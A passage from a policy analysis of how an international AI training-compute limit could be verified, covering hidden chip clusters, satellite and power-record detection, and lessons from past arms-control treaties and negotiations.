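Better records would help track future chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an open database that uses customs and production data to estimate how many AI chips each country has. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, with foreign inspectors checking samples. Those records would be good evidence for legal sales but much weaker evidence for chips that smugglers rerouted after the first sale.

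### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, begin with the principle that an agreement must control every group of chips large enough to break it. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and their paper of July 2026 divides enforcement into three problems:

- preventing escape, which means making sure that monitored facilities do no forbidden work;
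- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means making sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that are outside the system.

Koopmanschap and Barten then sorted the policies in eight published proposals under these headings. Far more of the policies deal with monitored facilities than with hidden ones. Six proposals include satellite surveillance and five include protection for whistleblowers. Only *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would make compute providers identify their customers. Koopmanschap and Barten class customer identification as a way of preventing escape, which seems right, since it cannot reveal a cluster that nobody rents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* contains none of the methods Koopmanschap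 and Barten list for finding hidden capacity.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the amount of computing that matters falls, detecting hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors at a monitored facility can, in the worst case, cut the power to every chip in it, and this works as well for a low limit as for a high one. Governments could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, or halt production if they could not, because the supply chain depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. There is no equivalent fallback for hidden chips. A smaller facility has fewer staff, uses less power and looks more like its neighbours, and there are more buildings like it to check.

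The three problems also affect one another. If governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement, because the hidden stock could not grow afterwards. Without that tracking, they would have to keep searching indefinitely.

How far the ranking holds depends on the limit and on how willing governments are to use the fallback. At a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the 50,000-chip cluster in the previous section could leave enough declared capacity unexplained for a covered run if its owner reached 60% utilisation, so without a shutdown, known sites are a serious problem too. Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their supply-chain argument is strongest for chips made by TSMC, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to extend it to Huawei's. Still, a tenfold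 drop in the limit makes unknown buildings harder to find without making known chips harder to monitor.

### From an owner to an address

Knowing who owns a chip does not mean knowing where it is. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million (78%) have a known owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese organisations as a group, and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further work to identify most of these owners and leave about a million chips unexplained, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

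The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is lower. Epoch AI measures computing power in that unit. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported Epoch AI's total as more than 15 million.

The upper bound of a million is also too low. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, and in counting chips by owner it assumes that they came from Nvidia's smaller customers rather than its largest ones. The smuggled chips would therefore be counted under smaller and unknown owners, and there could be 1.6 million of them.

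Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the facilities holding only 15% of the world total, but that figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. Epoch AI was covering 96 sites by late November, and its *Methodology* for the data-centre map gives 46% as of 3 December, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A small research organisation with commercial satellite images roughly tripled the located share, so much of the rest is unlocated because nobody has done the work. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Under an agreement, owners would declare many of the missing sites, and inspectors could concentrate on the chips not accounted for by a declaration or a mapped site.

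### How small a site can satellites spot?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. A data centre that powerful needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Such cooling is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

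The number rests on one piece of open research, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the smallest detectable size could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable facility and that intelligence agencies may do better.

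At 40% of peak speed, a site at the 10,000-chip floor could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, just under a third of the limit, and would need about 290 days to complete a covered run. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes and for the much lower limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What is visible from above |
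|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 3 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 79 years | 290 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellite detection is tolerable for enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a single site small enough to go undetected would take most of a year to finish one run of that size. Satellites are close to useless for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, since a site with a tenth as many chips as the smallest one they can detect could finish a banned run in a month.

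The limit would probably have to fall over time. If negotiators cut it to a third of its previous level each year, to keep up with the software progress that worries Scher and colleagues, a 10,000-chip site would need about 96 days to complete a run covered by the limit after one year, and 32 days after two. Satellites alone would therefore be a good safeguard against single undeclared sites for perhaps a year or two.

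These calculations assume that someone is already looking at an image of the right site, but finding a data centre is harder than recognising one in an image. Epoch AI finds candidate sites mainly through news, company announcements and earlier research, and warns that it could miss many below 100 megawatts. At the ratio of computing to power at Google's Omaha data centre, 100 megawatts would support about 84,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a covered run in roughly five weeks. Some of Amazon's standard buildings also hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, though Epoch AI expects that design to become rarer as chips run hotter.

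The search would be even harder if an owner were trying to hide a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

### What insiders, spies and power companies could add

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance. A state could use five of them without the other side's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Customs and financial records mainly improve the chip balance, for example by showing a surge of imports into a region whose declared sites do not need them. The other three help find a site or confirm a suspicion about one.

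Insiders can reveal a cluster's address and what its chips are doing, which images don't reliably show. Rewards for informants have worked in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that their information leads to, and three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million. That is less than a tenth of the price of 32,000 H100s. But a reward is worth little to an engineer whose own government can arrest her for talking, whether she works on a secret Chinese project or, under American secrecy law, at a classified site in Virginia.

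Outsiders can mostly only guess what intelligence services could find. Infrared cameras can detect the heat from chips. Sensors for vibration, noise and electrical emissions have to be close to a building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that public information is not enough to estimate how small a site the agencies could detect by combining all their methods. Intelligence is also awkward to use in public, because an accusation may expose its source. Scher and colleagues suggest electricity records as evidence that governments could share more easily with an international inspectorate.

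An AI cluster draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. A utility would notice a 10-megawatt customer with this pattern, but other facilities have similar loads. A 2023 estimate, which probably leaves out many Chinese sites, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Aluminium smelters, chemical plants and large hospitals can also look similar, as can cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137 with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. A 100-kilowatt cluster, enough for about 100 chips, would be among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Wasil and colleagues think energy readings can give a rough estimate of the FLOP a site has performed, but one accurate enough to catch only large violations.

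Power records are most useful alongside satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of revealing a site, and an informant and power records have a 30% chance each. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 75%. They are unlikely to be independent when one government owns the power company and polices the staff. If it withholds the records and frightens informants into silence, the chance falls back to 50%.

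### Are American clusters easier to find than Chinese ones?

Open sources cover the United States better. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's data are Chinese, and attributes this to what open sources can verify rather than to where companies are building. China's smaller stock of AI chips explains part of the difference. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China was about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025, which would correspond to about eight of the 86 sites. Epoch AI also accepts smaller sites outside the United States, so the shortfall is probably worse than three against eight, though much smaller than three against 83 suggests.

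Much of the remaining evidence comes from paperwork. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the applications often give the number and capacity of the generators, the owner and the address. For its *Google Omaha* page, which lists regulatory filings among its evidence, Epoch AI estimated one building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts from the size of its fans, and a permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Its *Huawei Horinger* page, on a campus in Inner Mongolia, relies on satellite images and company disclosures, with no such filings. It puts the campus at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two covered runs at once. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the site's real capacity could easily be 120 megawatts or 240.

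Press reports also help to locate data centres. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times, then searched satellite images of the county for cleared land and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Financial disclosure may matter more than either. From CoreWeave's stock-market filings and quarterly statements, Epoch AI estimates that the company owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 811,000 to 866,000. The width of that interval is less than the number of chips needed for two covered runs. Epoch AI can only attribute Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

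Chinese-made chips also weaken the first entry in the balance, because Western companies have no sales records for them. Analysts disagree widely about how many China can produce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* holds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because a finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory. Memory sales would therefore be a good check on Chinese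 production for now, but would become less useful as Chinese companies make more of their own memory.

American developers can be secretive too. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that the United States has no public list of planned data centres, and that companies often work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. Epoch AI's data-centre documentation adds that the contract deciding who uses a particular site is often secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that permits and company statements are insufficient on their own, and recommends an independent check using satellite images, which can be taken of both countries.

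Clusters of Chinese chips are also easier to see from orbit because they use more electricity for the same work. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, against 840 at Google's Omaha site and nearly 1,200 at SpaceX's Colossus 2. A site at the 10-megawatt floor would therefore hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips, or almost 12,000 at the Colossus ratio. The Huawei site would need around 600 days to complete a covered run, and an American site with the newest chips around 250. This advantage for Washington disappears wherever Chinese owners use smuggled Nvidia chips.

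Unlike Washington, Beijing publishes a figure for national AI computing power. China's industry ministry has reported 1,882 exaflops (an exaflops is 10^18 operations a second), according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. At the usual H100 rating, that is about 1.9 million H100s, close to the 1.86 million that China would have in the median column of the chip balance before retirements. The match may be a coincidence, because the ministry's figure covers a later date and may count operations differently. China also used to submit its best supercomputers to the Top500, an international ranking, but stopped as tensions with the United States grew, according to the same article. A government can stop such voluntary disclosure at any time, which is one reason to write disclosure duties into an agreement.

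A small percentage error in counting a large stock of chips can hide more chips than a large percentage error in counting a small one. The Star cites estimates that the United States holds 50% to 75% of the world's AI computing power, which would be 10 to 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Beijing could count that stock to within 5%, the uncertainty would be 500,000 to 750,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 16 to 23 covered runs at once.

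## How did earlier arms treaties deal with unequal inspection?

Most of the world's AI chips belong to American companies, so inspectors checking declarations of clusters would spend most of their time on American private property, while the strongest doubts about undeclared clusters would concern China. Earlier negotiators faced comparable imbalances. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sent inspectors into private industry, and a planned agreement on biological weapons would have done the same. The test-ban talks of 1963 and the later talks on troops in Central Europe concerned state property and stalled over numbers.

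### Nuclear plants in states without nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for the nuclear material in the other members' civil plants to check that none goes into bombs. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept these checks, called safeguards, so most of the burden would fall on countries with advanced civil industries and no bombs, such as West Germany, Italy and Japan.

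According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's first inspection rules, in the early 1960s, alarmed many governments, which feared industrial espionage in their most advanced plants. The exemption of the leading nuclear nations added to their concern. An official American history released by the U.S. Department of State (2018) records more specific complaints by September 1967. Roberto Gaja of the Italian foreign ministry said that Italy's constitution barred treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also worried that France might escape European controls and so attract nuclear investment. Japan's ambassador said that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules, and he wanted inspectors to check only the flow of nuclear material. Canada was willing to reconsider its complaint about discrimination if the United States and Britain publicly accepted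 inspection of their peaceful nuclear work.

On 2 December 1967, President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance", and a British minister made a similar offer two days later. Carter (1978), in *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement on Nuclear Safeguards*, explained that Johnson had wanted to show that inspection would not put any nation at a commercial disadvantage. The American offer therefore included private companies' power reactors and fuel plants. Willy Brandt, West Germany's foreign minister, welcomed it as a step towards equal controls. But at a NATO meeting on 6 December, West Germany still wanted an assurance that safeguards would be reciprocal, and Italy could not support any of the three drafts under discussion.

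The industrial states also won lighter inspection. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, already inspected its members' plants, and their governments wanted the IAEA only to spot-check its work. Soviet diplomats called this self-inspection. The rules that the IAEA's board approved in 1971 applied safeguards to nuclear material, not equipment, and limited routine inspections to "strategic points" agreed beforehand. Under a separate agreement, Euratom kept its own inspectors, who would spend more days at each plant than the IAEA's. Japan obtained similar terms. Fischer calls the IAEA negotiators' technical reasons for this special treatment "a convenient fiction", because West Germany and Japan would not have ratified the treaty without it. The Euratom and Japanese agreements took effect only in 1977.

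All five nuclear powers eventually made voluntary offers like Johnson's. The Soviet Union, which had usually dismissed foreign inspectors as a cover for Western spying, announced its offer in 1982, and China's agreement took effect in 1989. The IAEA has made little use of any of them, according to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013). Inspections cost money, and the agency learns almost nothing from checking a few civil plants in a country that already has the bomb. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US estimated that inspecting all the nuclear material at about 875 locations in the nuclear-armed states would take 35,000 person-days a year, compared with the 8,200 that the IAEA's inspections required at the time. In 2013, some governments were still asking the nuclear powers to open more plants, for the same reasons of fairness as in the 1960s.

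Johnson's offer earned some goodwill while demanding little of the United States, though the concessions on inspection probably did more to bring in West Germany and Japan. A similar gesture would be worth much less under a training limit. The limit would bind American companies too, so a visit to one of Google's or Meta's data centres could uncover a violation, which a visit to an American power reactor could not. If Washington offered access that inspectors never used, Beijing would gain nothing. The inspection workload looks manageable. At the 40 person-days per location implied by Brookhaven's estimate, the 96 data-centre sites that Epoch AI was covering in late November would need about 3,800 person-days a year, though checking training logs might well take longer than measuring uranium.

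The treaty also left a gap for navies. It forbids most members from making nuclear explosives but allows them to use nuclear material for other military purposes, so a state could withdraw uranium from inspection by saying it was fuel for a submarine. Negotiators attached conditions to such withdrawals but did not close the gap. It did little harm for decades because hardly any state without nuclear weapons wanted nuclear submarines. Canada announced in 1987 that it would buy a fleet of them, then dropped the plan in 1989. An exemption for military computing would be a much bigger gap, since every large army has a use for AI clusters.

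### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In December 1967, Philip Farley, a State Department official, proposed replacing the treaty's safeguards article with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He argued that the article covered only declared plants and would not work against deliberate concealment. The US arms control agency replied that states needed some assurance about their rivals, and that without it Egypt, for example, would go on suspecting Israel.

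Iraq proved Farley right about concealment. It had joined the treaty, and the IAEA had been inspecting its declared nuclear fuel since 1972. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working secretly on three methods of enriching uranium and on the design of a bomb. The IAEA's routine checks had correctly found no significant diversion of declared material, because the secret programmes did not use any. Some of the secret work took place at sites that the inspectors were already visiting. According to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, it was in buildings that they could not enter because the rules confined routine inspections to strategic points. European governments had pressed for that restriction to protect their industries.

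After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq powers that no state would accept voluntarily, including unrestricted access to any site without notice. By September 1994, they had made 634 visits to 151 sites. Yet they did not learn of a plan to quickly build a single bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel until August 1995, when a general defected and the Iraqi government handed over a large cache of documents. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director, had told its board in 1991 that the agency could find secret work if it had information about suspect sites (including governments' intelligence), an unquestioned right to visit them at short notice, and the Security Council's support.

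In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which meets part of Blix's list. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* explains that a state that joins must make a much broader declaration of its nuclear potential, and that the IAEA may question whether the declaration is correct and complete and visit many more places if necessary. Joining is voluntary, and by December 2021, 152 states had signed and 138 had put the protocol into effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Fairness mattered again, and the United States negotiated its own protocol although it had no duty to. Hirsch (2004) quotes a judgement that the American protocol was a significant factor in many non-nuclear states' early decisions to accept theirs.

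Governments accepted the wider inspections about 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, and only after a violation had shown that the old rules were too weak. AI software improves too quickly for a training limit to wait that long. Hidden computing would also be harder to detect than hidden enrichment. The IAEA sampled Iraq's rivers, lakes and canals twice a year for isotopes that an undeclared nuclear plant might release. A data centre releases heat, but the heat looks the same whatever the chips are computing.

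### Biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but includes no means of verifying compliance. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol to add verification, and in 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, produced a 218-page compromise text. States would declare certain laboratories and factories, and inspectors would make regular "transparency visits" to some of them. The United States expected to bear much of the burden because of the size of its biotechnology industry. It also had the most extensive biological defence programme that any participant had described.

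On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that no changes could rescue it. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001) prints his statement in full. He gave these reasons, among others:

- The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list changed constantly. A complete declaration was impossible.
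- States would declare an almost random selection of facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Most visits would be to the countries least likely to cheat.
- Visits could expose trade secrets. Even a factory's total capacity might reveal the size of its market and its likely profits.
- A company that used its right to cover things up might attract suspicion, and disproving a false accusation would cost it money.

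Mahley added that the United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information. Supporters therefore had little to offer him, since any change that strengthened detection would also have increased the risk to business.

Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had spoken in favour of using Toth's text of the protocol as the basis for a decision. The Arms Control Association pointed out that an expert study in which the United States took part had already found that useful measures were available. At the congressional hearing that produced Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), James Leonard, a former American ambassador, conceded that the text was imperfect but argued that completing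 it would improve American security. In Scoop's *US biological weapons stand a serious setback* (2001), New Zealand's disarmament minister said the world needed more confidence that countries were not hiding programmes. The two sides disagreed partly because supporters compared the protocol with a convention that had no checks, while Mahley asked whether the visits would deter a determined cheat.

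The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no permanent verification system. The American decision was one of several obstacles. Some delegations wanted all separate export controls on biological technology to end once the protocol took effect. One wanted to delete the references to confidential business information, arguing that it concerned only a few advanced countries.

Mahley's worry about trade secrets applies to in-house clusters. If Google or Meta declared its chips and workloads, competitors would learn how much capacity the company devotes to its models and how efficiently it uses that capacity. But China's AI companies have similar secrets, so Beijing would have reason to want such secrets protected too. Mahley's complaint about visiting the wrong countries also matters little in an agreement between two rivals that each see the other as the likely cheat.

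Whether there are too many sites to list depends on where the limit is set. Mahley contrasted biology with chemical weapons, whose ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants, so finding an undeclared plant would itself be grounds for suspicion. Clusters of 10,000 chips are more like those chemical plants. Only hundreds or low thousands of data centres worldwide are large enough to hold such a cluster, and many of them do other work. At the 16-chip threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, the list would start to look like the list of biological sites that Mahley thought impossible to compile.

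### Three inspections or seven

Seismographs can detect many underground nuclear tests from abroad, but in the early 1960s they could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union argued that each side's own instruments were enough. An equal quota of visits would have burdened the Soviet Union more, because its territory was much more closed to foreigners and it had more secrecy to lose.

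After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year as a political concession. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) recorded that the United States and Britain asked for seven on 1 April 1963. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, reminded Khrushchev that they had come down from about twenty, in a message printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. A newspaper report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a further compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev did not accept it. The treaty of 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them to continue underground. The Soviet Union then withdrew its offer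 of inspections.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers, three inspections and seven, were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not results from seismology. Some arithmetic supports him. In 1965 the arms control agency estimated that a good seismic network would leave about nine events a year above magnitude 4.5 unidentified. Suppose all nine were on Soviet territory and one was a test. Three random inspections would have a 33% chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 78% chance. If three of the nine were tests, three inspections would have a 76% chance of reaching at least one. Whether that is enough depends on how many tests a cheating state would need and how much it would fear exposure.

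By 1965, better instruments had made the original dispute less important. The agency calculated that three inspections would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. The American military chiefs were not persuaded, because they thought small secret tests would go unnoticed and so nobody would have a reason to request an inspection. The same objection applies to an undeclared cluster that nobody has spotted.

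Several non-aligned countries had proposed banning only tests large enough for seismographs to identify without inspections. The equivalent for AI would be a limit based on what satellites can see. The smallest site that satellites can reliably detect has about 10,000 H100s, which could perform roughly 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Enforcing a limit a little above that would depend much less on searching for single hidden sites. But seismology improved after 1963, whereas better software might soon make any limit that satellites could enforce too high to matter.

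The test-ban dispute is a less useful guide to inspecting private industry, because the inspectors would have examined a few patches of ground each year, and no company would have lost trade secrets. AI inspectors would visit busy commercial sites, probably many times a year. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying makes a state restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and critics at home cite the doubt to demand more access. He suggests designing the monitoring equipment so that the inspected side can verify exactly what information leaves its buildings, though nobody has yet shown that this would work against a hostile state.

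### Counting soldiers in Central Europe

Between 1973 and 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact held talks in Vienna on reducing their troops in Central Europe. NATO wanted to limit each alliance to about 700,000 ground troops in the region, which covered West Germany and the Benelux countries on one side and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. The Warsaw Pact had more soldiers there, so it would have to withdraw more.

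In 1976 the East said that it had about 805,000 ground troops in the area. Western estimates were about 150,000 higher. The East later accepted equal ceilings in principle. To reach 700,000, it would have had to remove about 105,000 soldiers by its own count and about 255,000 by the Western count. The two sides never settled the difference, which arose partly from disputes over which personnel to count. In December 1985 the West stopped insisting on agreed figures before the first withdrawals. It proposed cutting 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops, and asked for 30 inspections a year. The East objected to that much inspection, and the talks ended without a treaty.

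NATO needed those inspections more than the East did, because Western parliaments and newspapers already made much about their own armies public. Washington would be in a similar position with Chinese clusters. In Vienna, governments owned everything that inspectors would have seen, so protecting companies' trade secrets cannot explain why they failed to agree on a count.

The gap in the chip balance is proportionally much larger. The disputed soldiers were about a sixth of the Western estimate, while the range for smuggled chips alone is about 70% of the median estimate of the stock inside China. Chips should be easier to count than soldiers once inspectors have access, because they have serial numbers and come from a few manufacturers. A training limit also does not require the two countries to have equal numbers of chips, so they could sign one without first agreeing on the total.

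The treaty that eventually limited conventional forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, capped tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons, which are easier to count than troops. It also provided for on-site inspections. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy on secrecy and begun withdrawing troops from Eastern Europe without waiting for an agreement.

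## How does unequal coverage change which states would sign?

At least two states must sign a training limit, and each would compare what it would learn about its rival through inspections with what the rival would learn about it. Daley starts from the work of two political scientists, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, on why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one government needs more access than the other can safely give, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to a race. The problem is worst when satellites and spies cannot gather enough information, and inspectors have to enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

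Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argue that whether a technology causes this trouble depends on how easily an outsider can tell forbidden use from permitted use, and on how much civilian industry relies on the technology. Satellites can check missile silos well because silos are large and never move. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

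A building with 50,000 AI chips is easier to recognise than a fermenter because it needs so much power and cooling, but the same chips may run a chatbot one day and intelligence analysis the next. Daley lists what an inspector could learn while checking the size of a training run: how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. Cloud records reveal much less of this than an inspection could, but they also miss much more of the training.

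### A test for signing

The choice can be written as a simple inequality. A state signs if

q × V > C + E

where:

- q is the chance of catching the rival's violation in time to respond;
- V is the value to the state of the rival's restraint;
- C is the cost of the state's own restraint;
- E is the cost of what inspection reveals about the state.

Nobody has measured these, so the numbers in the rest of this section are invented. Suppose V is 10, C is 4, and the state can choose among three kinds of verification.

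| Verification | q | Gain (q × V) | E | Cost (C + E) | Does the state sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records alone | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Checked declarations | 0.6 | 6 | 1.5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Very intrusive inspection | 0.7 | 7 | 4 | 8 | No |

Very intrusive inspection catches the most violations, but it fails because it adds two and a half points of exposure and only one point of gain compared with checked declarations.

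Checked declarations pass by only half a point. They would fail if q fell below 0.55 or E rose above 2, so two officials who agree on every technical fact could still disagree about whether to sign. Daley illustrates such disputes with Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. A state can muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and called any remaining possibility of cheating disqualifying, while supporters stressed how difficult muffling would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it. Because 34 senators can block a treaty in the US, American opponents of a training limit would have to persuade only that many that q is too low.

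The definition of q counts only detection "in time". Daley points out that an agreement provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 29 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If owners reported once a quarter, the chance of a reporting date falling within those 29 days would be 29 ÷ 90, or about 32%. So q could not exceed about 0.3 for such a run, even if every report were honest, unless inspectors had another way to notice it. A 10,000-chip site needs about 290 days, so its owner would have to file at least three reports before the run finished.

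The test is also pessimistic, because it assumes the rival will cheat whenever it can. If the rival would comply anyway with probability p, the chance of getting its restraint becomes p + (1 − p) × q. At p = 0.3, cloud records alone narrowly pass, with a gain of 5.1 against a cost of 5, while very intrusive inspection still fails, with a gain of 7.9 against a cost of 8. Some trust therefore makes weak verification acceptable, but Washington and Beijing do not trust each other much on military computing.

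E may grow after states sign. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when a rival's analysts combine them with satellite images, hiring data and publications. The rival can also store the data and analyse them later with better AI. Better analysis also raises q, so better monitoring can make an agreement either easier or harder to accept.

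### What Washington would weigh

Records outside Beijing's control cover perhaps a quarter or a third of the AI computing power that Chinese organisations use, while records outside Washington's control cover almost none of the American total. Washington should therefore like an agreement based on cloud records better than Beijing would. But a Chinese government that meant to cheat would train on a state-owned or in-house cluster, which produces no foreign record. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their machines, so the agreement would cover them from the first day. Washington could reasonably fear that it would bind its own companies while missing a cluster that belongs to a Chinese ministry.

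An agreement on cloud records would also give Washington something it partly has already. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan suggests this may be one reason Washington left Chinese rentals alone for so long, since the rentals give it a view of what Chinese developers are doing. It is unclear how good that view is. Washington cannot get access to clusters inside China without Beijing's consent, so declarations about those clusters would be more useful to it than cloud records.

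American officials have mostly objected to outside authority itself. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has opposed any "globalist regulation" of super intelligence (SI), the administration's preferred term for AI. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News in November that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, both want regulations. The two positions are compatible if he means national rules that each government enforces on its own companies, but a rival would have no way to check whether those rules were being followed.

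Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argues that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official with that view will set C high, because any limit on training would also hold back this defence. Others in Washington would set C close to zero. According to VOA, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence whatever China does.

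### What Beijing would weigh

If an agreement required Oracle to report on ByteDance's clusters in Malaysia, an American company would be describing a Chinese company's work to an inspectorate, and US intelligence agencies could probably obtain the same records directly. Tan reports that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, though they have the technical ability to do so. Beijing could fairly call such reporting surveillance of its firms abroad, and it would get almost no comparable records of American training in return.

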